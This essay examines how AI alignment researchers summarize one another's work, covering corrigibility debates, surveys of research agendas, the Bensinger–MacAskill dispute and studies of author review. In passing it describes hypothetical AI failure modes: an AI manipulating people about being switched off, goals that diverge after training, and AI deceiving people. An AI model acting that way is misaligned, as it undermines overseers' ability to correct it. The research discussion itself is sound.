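Soares answered on MIRI's behalf with "More like" and his own version, in which corrigibility conflicts, at least on the surface, with the patterns of thought that make an AI successful at many kinds of task. He compared it to treating two oranges as worth one apple and one apple as worth one orange. Somebody who trades on those terms can swap two oranges for an apple, then the apple for one orange, and end up an orange short. In practice, the conflict seemed to go deeper, because attempts to remove it created new faults. One kind of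 AI would try to persuade people to switch it off whenever it was doing badly. Another would bet at absurd odds that nobody was going to switch it off.

Shah offered another interpretation, that perhaps the conflict had been obvious from the start and MIRI had wanted to check or show that it was deep and hard to remove. Soares said they had wanted to show the opposite, that the conflict was only superficial, and had failed.

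This sounded to Shah like his first version, and he asked why Soares hadn't just agreed with it. Soares said the framing felt foreign to him, particularly the talk of "building a version" of corrigibility and "making it compatible" with something else. He accepted that Shah might be able to tell that the two versions matched. But he couldn't have produced Shah's sentence himself without contorting his thoughts, and he didn't know whether that meant he had failed to get some important distinction across.

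Shah's tentative explanation was that Soares saw corrigibility as one fixed set of behaviours and utility maximisation as another, so that the only question was whether the two sets overlap. In that case nobody could "build" a new kind of corrigibility or "make" the answer different. Soares agreed that this was one of the main things that had felt wrong, but didn't fully endorse the new wording either.

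Shah was mostly right that the two descriptions matched. Both described the same attempt, but only Soares said that MIRI had hoped it would succeed and that it had failed. A newcomer who read only Shah's sentence might think that MIRI had run a neutral test and perhaps even passed it. Soares could have fixed this by adding a few words to Shah's version. He replaced the whole description instead, so Shah had to spend several messages looking for a disagreement that may not have existed.

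Soares was also relying on memory. He said he hadn't checked the paper for a long time and recalled that it covered only one attempted solution, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Most of the other attempts had probably come later. If so, some of the faults in his version may not be in the paper, and Shah's may have been the better description of it. Neither of them quoted the paper to check.

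#### The Ideological Turing Test

The argument over CIRL had made everyone a little defensive. Yudkowsky said he had written down the idea behind it in 2001, under another name. Shah admitted that he thought CIRL deserved more recognition, but said he had raised it to show that a powerful AI could devote itself to working out what people want. He had wrongly believed that Yudkowsky considered this mathematically impossible.

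Soares suspected that the real disagreement was about something else. MIRI had long hoped that an AI could eventually work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Soares thought CIRL was much the same idea "dressed up in different clothing", and people at MIRI were irritated when others presented CIRL as a reason to stop worrying about corrigibility. If Shah's argument persuaded researchers that deference would come naturally, they might neglect a problem that MIRI thought could kill everyone.

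He therefore suggested that Shah try to pass his or Yudkowsky's ITT by explaining which parts of the alignment problem remain after someone has decided to aim an AI at CEV, and why they are hard. Shah posted his answer eight minutes after saying he was working on it. He wrote that the main difficulty is getting the AI to care about CEV. Nobody can train an AI on CEV directly, because nobody can write CEV down. Even if someone could, the AI might learn another goal that agreed with CEV throughout training and diverged from it later. The problem is harder still because people can't read the inner workings of neural networks, competitors have reasons to rush, and there may be very little time between understanding the problem and facing it.

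Five minutes later, Soares judged this "Passable". He added that it obviously wasn't exhaustive, and gave the example of an AI that tends to kill you on the first real try if you get it wrong.

Caplan's hour of questioning would have been much tougher than the test Shah faced. Shah had one judge, who knew who he was and asked no follow-up questions. The judge had no reason to be strict, because the aim was to avoid explaining things Shah already knew. Shah didn't try to sound like someone from MIRI. He warned Soares that he was using his own terms because it was faster, and offered to translate.

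That warning may help explain why Soares was much more relaxed about this answer than about the sentence on the 2015 paper, which was also in Shah's terms. Shah had told him to expect unfamiliar wording in the answer, so he could ignore it. With the sentence about the paper, he had to wonder whether the wording reflected a different idea. Another explainer could easily do the same by telling the originator which words were chosen only for convenience.

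Soares gave Shah a pass, but Yudkowsky didn't recognise everything Shah attributed to MIRI. About two hours later, Yudkowsky replied to some of Shah's messages from that morning. Shah had suggested that Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility to survive failures, while others might want it to gradually steer an AI towards good goals. Yudkowsky called this "a weird thing to say in my own ontology" and didn't find the distinction useful. Soares wasn't sure that he himself could pass the ITT of someone who hoped to make every step of an AI's thinking corrigible, a view he associated with Christiano.

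#### A claim that Shah could check with a proof

In one exchange, Shah defended his own position against Ngo's reading of it. Shah had said that a CIRL agent asks relevant questions about what is good, acts conservatively while it is unsure, and prefers actions that are good on any reasonable view. Ngo replied that you could say the same about AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, by replacing "goodness" with "winningness". For example, AlphaStar sends out scouts to learn more about how to win. Ngo also argued that being unsure which goal to pursue is exactly equivalent to having a known goal and being unsure of some fact about the people involved.

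Shah agreed at once that the two descriptions of CIRL were equivalent, because he had proved it himself in a paper. Ngo and Shah could settle this point more easily than Soares and Shah could settle theirs, since a theorem doesn't depend on whether the wording feels foreign. But the proof couldn't settle their disagreement about what Shah had been using CIRL to argue. Ngo thought that unless Shah knew how to point CIRL at goodness, he didn't have an algorithm with those properties. Shah replied that he had never claimed to know how to write one, only that such an algorithm could exist, and he asked Ngo which step of that argument was wrong.

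### Soares's imaginary researchers

The following year, Soares took on a much larger job, explaining other researchers' plans. He thought most of the field was ignoring a danger he called the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities could suddenly start to work in many new areas while whatever had kept it aligned stopped working. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) presents the plans as invented conversations. An "imaginary" version of each researcher proposes something, and Soares explains why it doesn't solve the problem.

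He warned readers that these characters "are not the same as the people themselves" and that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals in important ways. He based one conversation on a recent talk with Hubinger and another on his last discussion with Vivek Hebbar, and he had argued in person with Owen Cotton-Barratt about training AI to be truthful. He attributed a plan called ELK, for "eliciting latent knowledge", to Ryan Greenblatt because, when he last tried to understand it, Christiano had been on vacation. He apologised for not engaging with the authors in much more depth first, and put off a fuller exchange with Ngo and Shah because he didn't want to delay the post any longer.

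Several researchers told him that he had got them wrong.

| Soares's version | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|
| Wentworth now works mostly on describing human values | He had never spent much time on this; it came up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky |
| Ngo or Shah can't see why Soares is worried | Ngo was worried too, and couldn't see why Soares was so confident |
| ELK will reveal when an AI starts to consider deceiving people | Someone working on ELK said they don't rely on asking an AI whether it is deceptive, because it might not know |
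| One plan is to have the AI ask people about ambiguous cases | The researcher called this a minor part of the work, and apologised for having "again failed to communicate" |

The mistake about Wentworth was the easiest to avoid. Soares had praised his earlier idea as a real attempt on the hard problem, then had the imaginary Wentworth admit that he wasn't working on it much. Wentworth was actually spending most of his time on how AI systems represent concepts, which is much closer to what Soares had praised. Wentworth could have corrected this in a one-line email, and readers deciding whose research to support would have thought better of his work.

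Ngo's correction was more subtle. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, which is high for a prediction of disaster. Soares had acknowledged the simplification by labelling this character a "fairly straw version" of someone with Ngo's or Shah's intuitions. But readers would still have wrongly concluded that Ngo was unconcerned, even though he had recently written a similar post about why various research directions might fail.

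One reader said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases. They thought a critic who quotes what people wrote doesn't need to pass anyone's ITT, because readers can check the criticism even if the critic misunderstands the author. This is good advice for critics of published papers, but it would have been harder for Soares to follow, since he had learned about some of these plans in conversation and had trouble finding Hubinger's plan in Hubinger's writing.

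The researchers corrected Soares's account of their plans only in the comments, after the post was published, so readers who skipped those missed the corrections. His invented conversations prompted corrections that the researchers might otherwise never have written down. Another reader praised Soares for engaging seriously with so many people's work, which this reader considered rare in the field.

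The comments contained further misreadings. Christiano recommended working on the hardest concrete difficulties researchers can identify. Wentworth, whom Soares had just misrepresented, said in what he called an uncharitable summary that Christiano was assuming that describing the problem concretely isn't the hard part. Christiano didn't think this was a great summary. By "concrete" he meant that researchers should be able to give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change their minds if it doesn't turn up where they expected. He didn't mean that the difficulty had to be formalized.

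### When somebody went back to the text

Nobody in these disputes showed that an originator had misdescribed their own writing, but people seldom checked the text. Soares described the 2015 paper from memory, and most of the complaints about his own post concerned what researchers believed or were working on, which they knew better than he did.

When Christiano did go back to his own words, they supported him. In his critique, Yudkowsky had argued that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned as a whole. Shah's newsletter summarised Christiano's reply in one sentence, saying that he was optimistic because there is no "optimization pressure to be unaligned". This infuriated one reader, who wrote that such pressure obviously exists, even among ordinary people, and that anyone who claimed to have removed it was deluding himself. The reader gave this as the fundamental reason for not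 trusting Christiano "to not destroy the world".

Christiano asked where he had made that claim. He quoted the passage Shah had summarised, which said his goal was to build weak agents without harmful optimisation and then combine them without introducing any. Shah had presented this aim as a fact. Christiano admitted that he often wrote sloppily and offered to edit the text if it was at fault. He also told the reader that it would have been fair to criticise his writings for giving no real reason to expect success.

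The quotation from the paper on truthful AI is less clear-cut. Soares's imaginary Cotton-Barratt hopes that alignment will be much easier if developers can train AI systems to be truthful. The alignment appendix's main author objected that such training wasn't, by itself, a plan for solving the central problems, and quoted a passage from the appendix in which the team expected to meet many of the same difficulties as other alignment researchers. But the team also suggested in that passage that truthfulness, if it worked for very capable systems, "might provide a solution outright". The author was right that the team hadn't promised to avoid the hard problems, but Soares could have cited those five words to support his reading of the proposal.

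## Surveys of many agendas, and AI models as checkers

Soares apologised for not consulting more of the researchers whose plans he criticised. Consulting everyone is even harder for someone surveying the whole field. If a writer emails drafts to 24 research groups, and each has an 80% chance of replying within two weeks, the chance that all 24 reply in time is about 0.5%. The writer will almost certainly have to wait longer or publish some entries that the groups haven't checked.

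### Larsen and Lifland's 24 entries

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published first and took corrections afterwards. Their 2022 overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, has 24 entries on organisations, individual researchers and projects. It took about 75 hours, including their opinions and charts, or roughly three hours an entry, whereas Nguyen had spent about four weeks on Christiano's agenda alone.

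They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them, citing "Cunningham's Law", the joke that the best way to get a right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. They warned that the people doing the work had not endorsed the post. In a footnote, they said they might revise it in response to comments but didn't promise to, and they invited researchers to submit summaries of their own approaches.

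Five of the 24 entries mention a change or addition that came from an insider.

| Entry | Insider | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Thomas Woodside, an employee | Larsen rewrote the entry slightly and recommended Woodside's comment |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Jesse Clifton, who worked there | Larsen added topics and explained how a sister foundation differs |
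| DeepMind | Rohin Shah | The entry describes many projects and no single agenda |
| Fund for Alignment Research | Adam Gleave, a board member | Larsen and Lifland copied in Gleave's own description |
| Truthful AI | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Larsen added that the project doesn't aim to solve the hardest part of alignment |

The other 19 have no such note, and readers can't tell why. Some of those researchers may have read their entry and found nothing wrong, while others may never have seen it. Larsen and Lifland also reported a fairly large edit after feedback, so they may have corrected some of these entries without marking them.

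Clifton objected to "foundational game theory research" as a description of CLR's scope. Larsen added other topics to the entry, but the table at the top of the post still uses that phrase to sum up CLR's work. Many readers of a 24-entry survey will read only the table. Clifton would have had to reread the post after the correction to catch this.

Another CLR researcher disputed that people there think more transparency between AI systems is good for cooperation. Transparency makes some good outcomes possible, but this researcher and others were unsure whether more of it would help overall. The entry reads "transparency can increase cooperation", which is true but leaves out this uncertainty.

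Soares's post had already received a similar correction about Truthful AI, and Larsen and Lifland list that post among earlier overviews. The people behind Truthful AI had to explain its aims again because a correction in the comments on one survey does little to prevent a similar mistake in the next.

#### Who can speak for an organisation

Several insiders qualified their corrections. In the comments on the overview, Shah said his list covered things that particular people did and might not represent the views of even DeepMind's safety team. Woodside said nobody else at CAIS had reviewed his comment. A former CHAI intern said CHAI was a collection of researchers doing different things, and that the agenda of its leader, Stuart Russell, only sometimes overlapped with his students' agendas.

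Christiano could say whether a summary matched his view because the agenda was his own, but no one person at DeepMind or CHAI could speak for the whole organisation in that way. An insider's comment can make an entry on an organisation much better informed, but other insiders may still disagree with it.

#### The entries that were hardest to check

David Krueger, who runs a lab at Cambridge, pointed out that the first version left out academic groups such as his. He and other commenters suggested additions, and six of the 24 entries now cover groups they named. Lifland offered to add write-ups if the academics sent them in. Another commenter thought the academics must find it frustrating to be left out and then asked to explain work they had already published.

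Reading that work only partly solved the problem. One person in the discussion spent about two hours on academic papers and websites, and could quickly summarise the research but struggled to work out its motivation. Another argued that the field should stop judging work by its motivation, because some research that isn't meant to reduce catastrophic risk is more relevant than research that is. But the overview is supposed to explain why people do their research, and academic papers often don't say how the work relates to catastrophic risk.

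Larsen admits these gaps in the entries themselves. He isn't sure why Krueger chose his research directions or what Dylan Hadfield-Menell is currently working on, and he doesn't understand Sam Bowman's research well enough to comment. These admissions help readers more than the general disclaimer because they show which entries to trust least.

Waiting for corrections works best when the researchers read the forum. One commenter had heard academics dismiss LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as an echo chamber that nobody else reads. So the entries Larsen and Lifland knew least about were probably also the least likely to get corrected.

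More reading couldn't have filled some gaps, because the information wasn't public. A commenter reported that Anthropic was also working on inner alignment, roughly the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal it is trained on, but hadn't published the work yet. For Anthropic, the table lists only outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal, followed by a question mark. Another commenter had once sent Stuart Armstrong a draft that discussed a difficulty with his approach. Armstrong replied that he had a great answer but couldn't make it public yet, so a survey couldn't have included it even with his help.

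Researchers who check their own entries also can't judge whether the overview gives each group the right share of space and credit. One reader complained that it described the work of DeepMind's 20-plus alignment researchers in slightly less detail than that of Team Shard, a small group that had existed for a few months. The reader suggested showing how many people worked on each approach and for how long, and the table now has a column for this. Another reader thought the overview credited Team Shard with an insight that well-informed people had had for at least five years. Larsen added a note that the insight wasn't new.

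A LessWrong moderator wanted to promote the post but held off while corrections were still coming in, which gave insiders some time to respond before it reached a larger audience. Larsen and Lifland recorded their last update within about two months of publication. A reader asked for a new version almost two years after the post appeared.

### A survey that starts again every year

Gavin Leech and his co-authors have published a survey each year. In the first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), they complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old to be useful and that there was no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or renamed. They called their post "mostly just a big index" of the active agendas they could find.

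An index makes fewer claims than a set of summaries, so researchers have less to correct. But the authors acknowledged that even a list of links is "plenty subjective", and they assigned each piece of work to a single cluster. Suppose a researcher studies the inside of neural networks to catch AI systems that deceive people. The survey could list this work under interpretability or deception. The researcher might find every sentence in the entry accurate and still think the entry is in the wrong place.

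For the third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the authors went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and organised about 800 links. They called the review shallow because they were specialists in almost none of it and had spent only about two hours on each entry. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to every entry, so readers learn less from it than from Larsen's admission about Bowman's research.

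A yearly edition gives researchers another chance to correct an entry and gives the survey's authors a reason to recheck it. But a researcher who approved an entry in 2023 needs to read the new version if the authors rewrite it in 2025.

One reader asked how much of the 2025 review was written by AI. The authors replied that they had written all of it themselves, and pointed to notes on how they had used language models.

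### Summaries written by AI models

Anyone with two hours for each entry will be tempted to let a model read the papers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) tested one risk of doing so, which is that the summaries draw broader conclusions than the papers do. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A summary would be too broad, for instance, if it said that a drug helps patients when the paper said only that it helped the patients in one trial.

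Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. But the newest came out in early 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model makes the mistake. People make it too, as Nguyen did when describing Christiano's agenda.

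Someone explaining an agenda can also write the summary and ask a model to check it. This is easier in some ways, because the model only has to compare two texts. A dispute in autumn 2025 shows how useful such a check can be and what it would have missed.

### Bensinger's summary of MacAskill

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone and calls for a worldwide halt to its development. The philosopher William MacAskill posted a short, critical review of the book. He called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", but he thought the proposed halt was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted from more practical technical and governance work.

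Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, began *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by summarizing MacAskill's view. He wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He listed what he thought MacAskill must believe, including that the AI companies would be careful and that government monitoring of computing power was a bad idea. He hedged with phrases like "as far as I can tell". He evidently hadn't checked the summary with MacAskill, because he later said he had expected MacAskill to accept these premises and argue from there.

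Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong user who had once asked to repost Cotra's summary, thought Bensinger was relying too heavily on one paragraph. MacAskill's words, taken literally, rejected any law against companies charging ahead with AI as they had been. Habryka thought MacAskill had probably meant to reject an immediate global ban enforced with crude tools, and would likely support regulation, monitoring of computing power and even a pause under some conditions. Bensinger added a note at the top of his post, apologising if he had misunderstood.

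Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification paper, then contacted Bensinger, who posted their conversation. Shlegeris had considered the summary "a ridiculous straw man" and had at first suspected dishonesty or sloppiness, but now thought Bensinger was genuinely confused. He had also had AI models assess the summary. Going only by MacAskill's review, they described it as "inaccurate and unfair". He suggested that Bensinger try checking summaries this way in future.

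Shlegeris knew MacAskill and had discussed AI with him, so he might have been reading things into the review that weren't there. Claude had roughly the same impression, which made him think his extra knowledge didn't fully explain his own. This was a sensible use of a model, since it could stand in for a reader who had never met the author.

This is still weak evidence. Shlegeris didn't report how he worded the question, and someone who already thinks a summary is a straw man can easily ask in a way that invites agreement. The models had probably also seen some of MacAskill's other writing during training, so they may not have been judging by the review alone.

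#### How Bensinger explained the mistake

Bensinger gave two reasons for his mistake. He hadn't talked to MacAskill enough or seen enough of his other writing on AI, and he thought MacAskill had played down some of his own worries in the review. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but he didn't think the correct reading would have been easy to reach.

Shlegeris asked Bensinger what he had made of the words "enormously important". Bensinger said they hadn't stood out. He had taken them mainly as a signal that MacAskill didn't dismiss the risk of a takeover altogether, which would give MacAskill's criticism of the book more force. He thought MacAskill might have been politely describing a risk of one in 10,000. He still associated MacAskill with an earlier period when, as he remembered it, MacAskill was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes.

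So Bensinger did use context from outside the review, but it was out of date or wrong. MacAskill later asked which version of himself Bensinger had in mind, since even his early book *Doing Good Better* treats preventing near-term catastrophes as a top priority.

#### MacAskill's answer

MacAskill eventually replied under the post. He confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him and went through the worst errors.

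| Bensinger's version | MacAskill's reply |
|---|---|
| Governments should sit back | He wants to pursue many technical and governance measures at once, including ways to slow AI at the critical stage |
| AI systems that do AI research won't speed things up too much | He expects massive acceleration, with a best guess of three to five years' progress in one year |
| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He generally wants society to have more options |
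| The people who build superintelligence will use it wisely | He expects people to get the future wrong even if alignment goes well |
| The world should race to build superintelligence | He has written about the need to slow down once AI starts to improve itself rapidly |

MacAskill accepted that his sentence about governing computing power was poorly worded. He also had some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound alarmed enough, since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. He put the risk at 1% to 10% and described the current situation as crazy.

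The outcome was clear, but readers of the original post could easily miss it. Bensinger promised in his note to link to any reply from MacAskill. MacAskill replied in the comments, but the note has no link to his reply, and the disputed summary still appears below the note.

To avoid putting his own slant on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarise its argument from a PDF, then describe what readers would think the book was about. Yudkowsky and Soares could check the summary against their text, but the description is a prediction about other people, which can't be checked by reading the book more closely. It included the phrase "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto, which they might well reject as a description of their argument even if it is a good prediction of what readers will remember.

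### What a model can and cannot check

A model could have compared Bensinger's summary with the review and flagged that MacAskill had recommended governance work, which doesn't fit with telling governments to sit back. It could also have flagged that a risk he called enormously important seemed to play little part in the summary.

Checkers are also well suited to catching changes in the strength of a claim. Shlegeris thought people at MIRI often hear "X will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that X will be fine", even when Y is a feature of the world rather than anyone's plan. A checker can catch this by looking for "probably" in the author's text, without knowing anything else about the author.

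The badly worded sentence is harder to check. Habryka agreed with Bensinger about its literal meaning, so a strict comparison with the text might have supported Bensinger on that point. Habryka reached a better reading by asking which position a reasonable person in MacAskill's place would hold. A good model can make the same kind of guess, but MacAskill would still need to confirm it.

Some of MacAskill's views were also closer to Bensinger's version than a comparison of the two texts would suggest. MacAskill rejected the claim that he wanted a race, but added that there was a "grain of truth" in it. He went back and forth on whether to speed up AI now, and leaned towards thinking that a little more speed would be mildly good, partly because society would recognise the problem earlier and have more time to work on aligning stronger systems. A model with only the review would probably have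 marked the claim about racing as unsupported, which is correct, but that label doesn't show whether the author disagrees, half agrees or has never thought about it.

Bensinger could have asked MacAskill which it was. He later said he should have posed a series of dilemmas, pointing out an awkward consequence of each position MacAskill might hold and asking which one he accepted. A model that flags unsupported claims can help an explainer decide what to ask. Here, one question about monitoring computing power would have removed one of the worst errors before publication.

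The same division of work would suit a survey. A model could check all of Larsen and Lifland's entries quickly, and would have a good chance of detecting that the table still describes CLR in words a CLR researcher had rejected. It couldn't have provided information about Anthropic's unpublished research or Krueger's reasons for choosing his topics. Explainers who ran this check first could send each researcher two or three specific questions instead of a whole draft, and busy people would be more likely to answer.

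## What an author's endorsement can certify

When busy researchers answer an email from someone summarizing their work, they often write only a few words. Yudkowsky called one replacement sentence for Shah's newsletter "Workable", and Christiano called the body of Cotra's post "mostly fine". How much such a reply should reassure readers depends on what they want to know about the summary.

### Four things an approval could mean

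Maria, the baker in the earlier example, opposes the bicycle lane because it would remove the bay where a lorry drops off her flour. Suppose Tom drafts a new text for the residents' meeting, and she approves it.

If Tom has written "Maria is against the lane as planned", the text is accurate but leaves out that she would support the lane if the bay stayed. If he adds this, the text is also complete, but the residents have never seen the flour lorry, which comes at five in the morning, and they assume the bay is for customer parking. They will think that is what Maria cares about. Even if Tom explains the flour deliveries and everybody understands her perfectly, she could still be wrong, because the council's latest plan might keep the bay.

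Maria's approval could mean that nothing in the text is badly wrong, that nothing important is missing, that the residents will come away with her view, or that her view is true. She is the best person to spot a false statement about what she thinks, and she can also spot omissions if she remembers to look for them. But she is a poor judge of what "the bay" will mean to the residents, because she knows which bay Tom has in mind. Her approval is also no evidence about the council's plan, since everyone already knew she believed her own view.

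When the subject is technical, readers can easily mistake an author's endorsement of a summary for evidence that the ideas in it are right. Christiano's endorsement of Zhu's FAQ gave critics a good reason to address their arguments to the FAQ, but it didn't make iterated amplification any more likely to work.

### From silence to "I would have written this"

The table ranks some common responses to a summary from weakest to strongest. It has no column for truth because none of these responses is evidence that the summarized claims are true.

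| Response | Nothing badly wrong? | Nothing important missing? | Will readers get the originator's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Slightly, if the originator read it | No | No |
| "Mostly fine" | For most of the text, though something probably is wrong | No | No |
| "Workable" | Yes, for the sentence in question | No | No |
| "No major disagreements" | Yes | No | No |
| "A reasonable representation of my views" | Yes | Partly | Partly |
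| "I would have written this" | Yes | Yes | As well as they would from the originator's own writing |

The biggest step is from "no major disagreements" to "a reasonable representation". Christiano would presumably have no major disagreement with a summary of his agenda that said only "Training powerful AI safely is difficult." But to call it a reasonable representation, he would have to compare it with the rest of his views, and he would notice that nearly all of them were missing. Zhu's endorsement note includes both phrases, which makes it stronger than most.

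None of the originators in the earlier cases said "I would have written this", and even that wouldn't guarantee a faithful summary. Careful readers misunderstood Christiano's own posts for years, so a summary he could have written himself might confuse them in the same ways.

#### When weak praise is bad news

A lukewarm response can also make a summary look worse than no response would. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 students in Cardiff to rate whether a university should accept an applicant to study mathematics, before and after reading a reference. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the ratings fell. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term made no reliable difference. When the teacher first praised the applicant's mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings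 slightly.

The students reasoned that a maths teacher would have mentioned James's ability if he had any. In general, an omission counts against a claim if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. This holds for the teacher but not for the tutor, who wouldn't know about James's maths either way.

Readers need to know how carefully an originator read a summary before they can interpret the originator's response to it. Suppose an originator reads a summary twice, answers questions about it for a week, and then writes that it contains no major errors. Readers can reasonably suspect that the originator considered calling it a good summary and decided against it. The same words mean much less from someone who only skimmed the summary, because that person wasn't in a position to say anything stronger.

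#### What silence means from someone with a motive

Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, studied what people infer when a source says nothing. Their 325 participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of the government's tax reforms. Participants took silence about whether the reforms had made the country richer as a sign that they hadn't, and silence about whether the reforms had worsened the national debt as a sign that they had. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal.

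Young and colleagues explain this as a conflict between what the politician wants people to believe and the need to be accurate. Originators can face the same conflict. If a summary exaggerates how well an experiment worked, the originator may like the exaggeration but feel uncomfortable confirming it, and can avoid the problem by saying nothing. If the summary makes the experiment sound worse than it was, the originator has a clear reason to complain. Silence is therefore better evidence that a summary isn't too harsh than that it isn't too generous.

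An explainer can learn more from the originator by asking directly whether a passage overstates the results. An honest originator will then find it harder to let the exaggeration stand. If the originator doesn't answer, they may simply be busy, just as participants in the experiment allowed that a junior politician might not know.

### A simple model of review

Let p be the chance that a summary contains a serious error before the originator sees it. Let c be the chance that the originator catches and reports the error if there is one. To do this, the originator has to read the passage, notice the problem, and tell the explainer, so c is the product of the chances of these three steps. Assume for now that originators never object to a sound summary. If no objection arrives, the chance that the summary contains a serious error is:

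p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose p is 0.4, so 40 of 100 summaries contain a serious error. If c is 0.7, the originators report 28 of these errors and miss 12. The other 60 summaries are sound, so 72 receive no objection. Of those 72, 12 (about 17%) contain a serious error.

| The originator | Chance of reading the passage | Chance of noticing the error | Chance of reporting it | c | Chance of an error after no objection |
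|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 1 | 7/8 | 4/5 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Reads half of it carefully | 1/2 | 7/8 | 4/5 | 0.35 | 30% |
| Skims half of it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 0.2 | 35% |
| Never opens it | 0 | – | – | 0 | 40% |

An originator who skims half the draft reduces the risk very little, even though each of the three steps has at least an even chance of happening. Busy people tend to do worse at all three, because they read less of the draft, read it less carefully, and put off writing the email.

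If the originator reads only half of a summary, telling readers which half helps them a great deal. Suppose a summary has at most one serious error, equally likely to be in either half, and the originator reads the first half carefully without objecting. The overall risk of 30% is then about 7% for the first half and 23% for the second. Readers who know this can rely on the first half and check the second themselves. Nguyen let readers do this by warning them where Christiano stopped reading.

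A second reading by the originator may help less than expected. If it had a 70% chance of catching an error that the first reading missed, and again raised no objection, the risk of a remaining error would fall from about 17% to about 6%. But if the originator missed the error because an ambiguous sentence seemed clear, it will probably seem just as clear the second time, and the risk will stay near 17%. Another reviewer with different blind spots would be more useful.

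Originators also object to things that are roughly right, as Yudkowsky arguably did when he rejected Shah's "an improvement, but not a big one". This makes silence a little less reassuring. Suppose a careful originator objects to 30% of sound summaries. Out of 100 summaries, the number with no objection falls from 72 to 54, but these still include the 12 with missed errors, so the risk rises from 17% to 22%.

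### Why an originator can miss an error

Noticing may be the weakest of the three steps. Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* (2007) collects experiments, mostly by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, on how badly people judge what their words will mean to someone who doesn't know what they know.

In one of the stories, Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Keysar told some participants that the meal had been bad, and 59% of them thought Mark was being sarcastic and June would realise it. Of those who believed the meal had been good, only 3% expected her to hear sarcasm. June got the same message in both versions and knew nothing about the meal. *Illusory transparency revisited*, a later study from Stony Brook University, replicated the effect with the original stories.

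In another experiment, Keysar and a colleague told some people that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" meant the future looked good, and told others that it meant the future looked gloomy. Each group thought that someone who had never heard the idiom would guess the meaning that group had just learned. Similarly, Christiano might approve a summary that uses his phrase "short-term preferences" without defining it, not realising that newcomers will take it to mean passing whims.

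#### A test with speakers and listeners

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had speakers read out ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", while trying to convey one of the meanings. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. When listeners misunderstood, speakers still believed they had been understood in 46% of cases.

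Josh Schonwald reversed the meaning of this last figure in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a news article from the psychologists' own university. He wrote that when speakers thought they had got through, they were wrong 46% of the time. Only the version in the previous paragraph fits the totals. Speakers recognised 88% of their successes and mistook 46% of their failures for successes, which adds up to the 72% they expected. Schonwald quotes Keysar throughout the article. If Keysar saw a draft, he could easily have missed the mistake, because he knew what the 46% referred to.

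The experiment is weaker evidence about author review than it looks. Keysar and Henly also tested people who knew the intended meaning but only overheard the conversation. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how often listeners understood, and an originator reading someone else's draft is in some ways more like them than like the speaker. Still, participants in the restaurant story weren't the speaker either, and knowing about the bad meal was enough to mislead them. An originator, who has known about the agenda for years, may be misled in the same way.

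Working closely together may not solve the problem. *All research*, a page from a University of Chicago laboratory, mentions evidence that close friends overestimate each other's understanding even more. It also describes a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern didn't realise which piece of information the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handover as high quality. Similarly, an originator and an explainer could talk for months, both be satisfied, and still disagree about the main point.

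#### Failing to recognise a reversal

Originators may not notice even when a summary gives the opposite of their view. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate how strongly they agreed with 12 moral or political statements, then to read a few of the statements aloud and explain their answers. By then, a hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the statements they read, for example by changing "ought to be forbidden" to "ought to be permitted" in a statement about governments monitoring email. Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected. Even when their answers were at the extreme ends of the scale, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals.

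An originator would surely do better with an agenda that took years to develop. The experiment partly supports this, because politically active participants noticed more of the reversals on current issues than on abstract principles. But summaries of agendas rarely reverse a claim so bluntly, and a subtle change of scope or emphasis is harder to spot than "permitted" in place of "forbidden".

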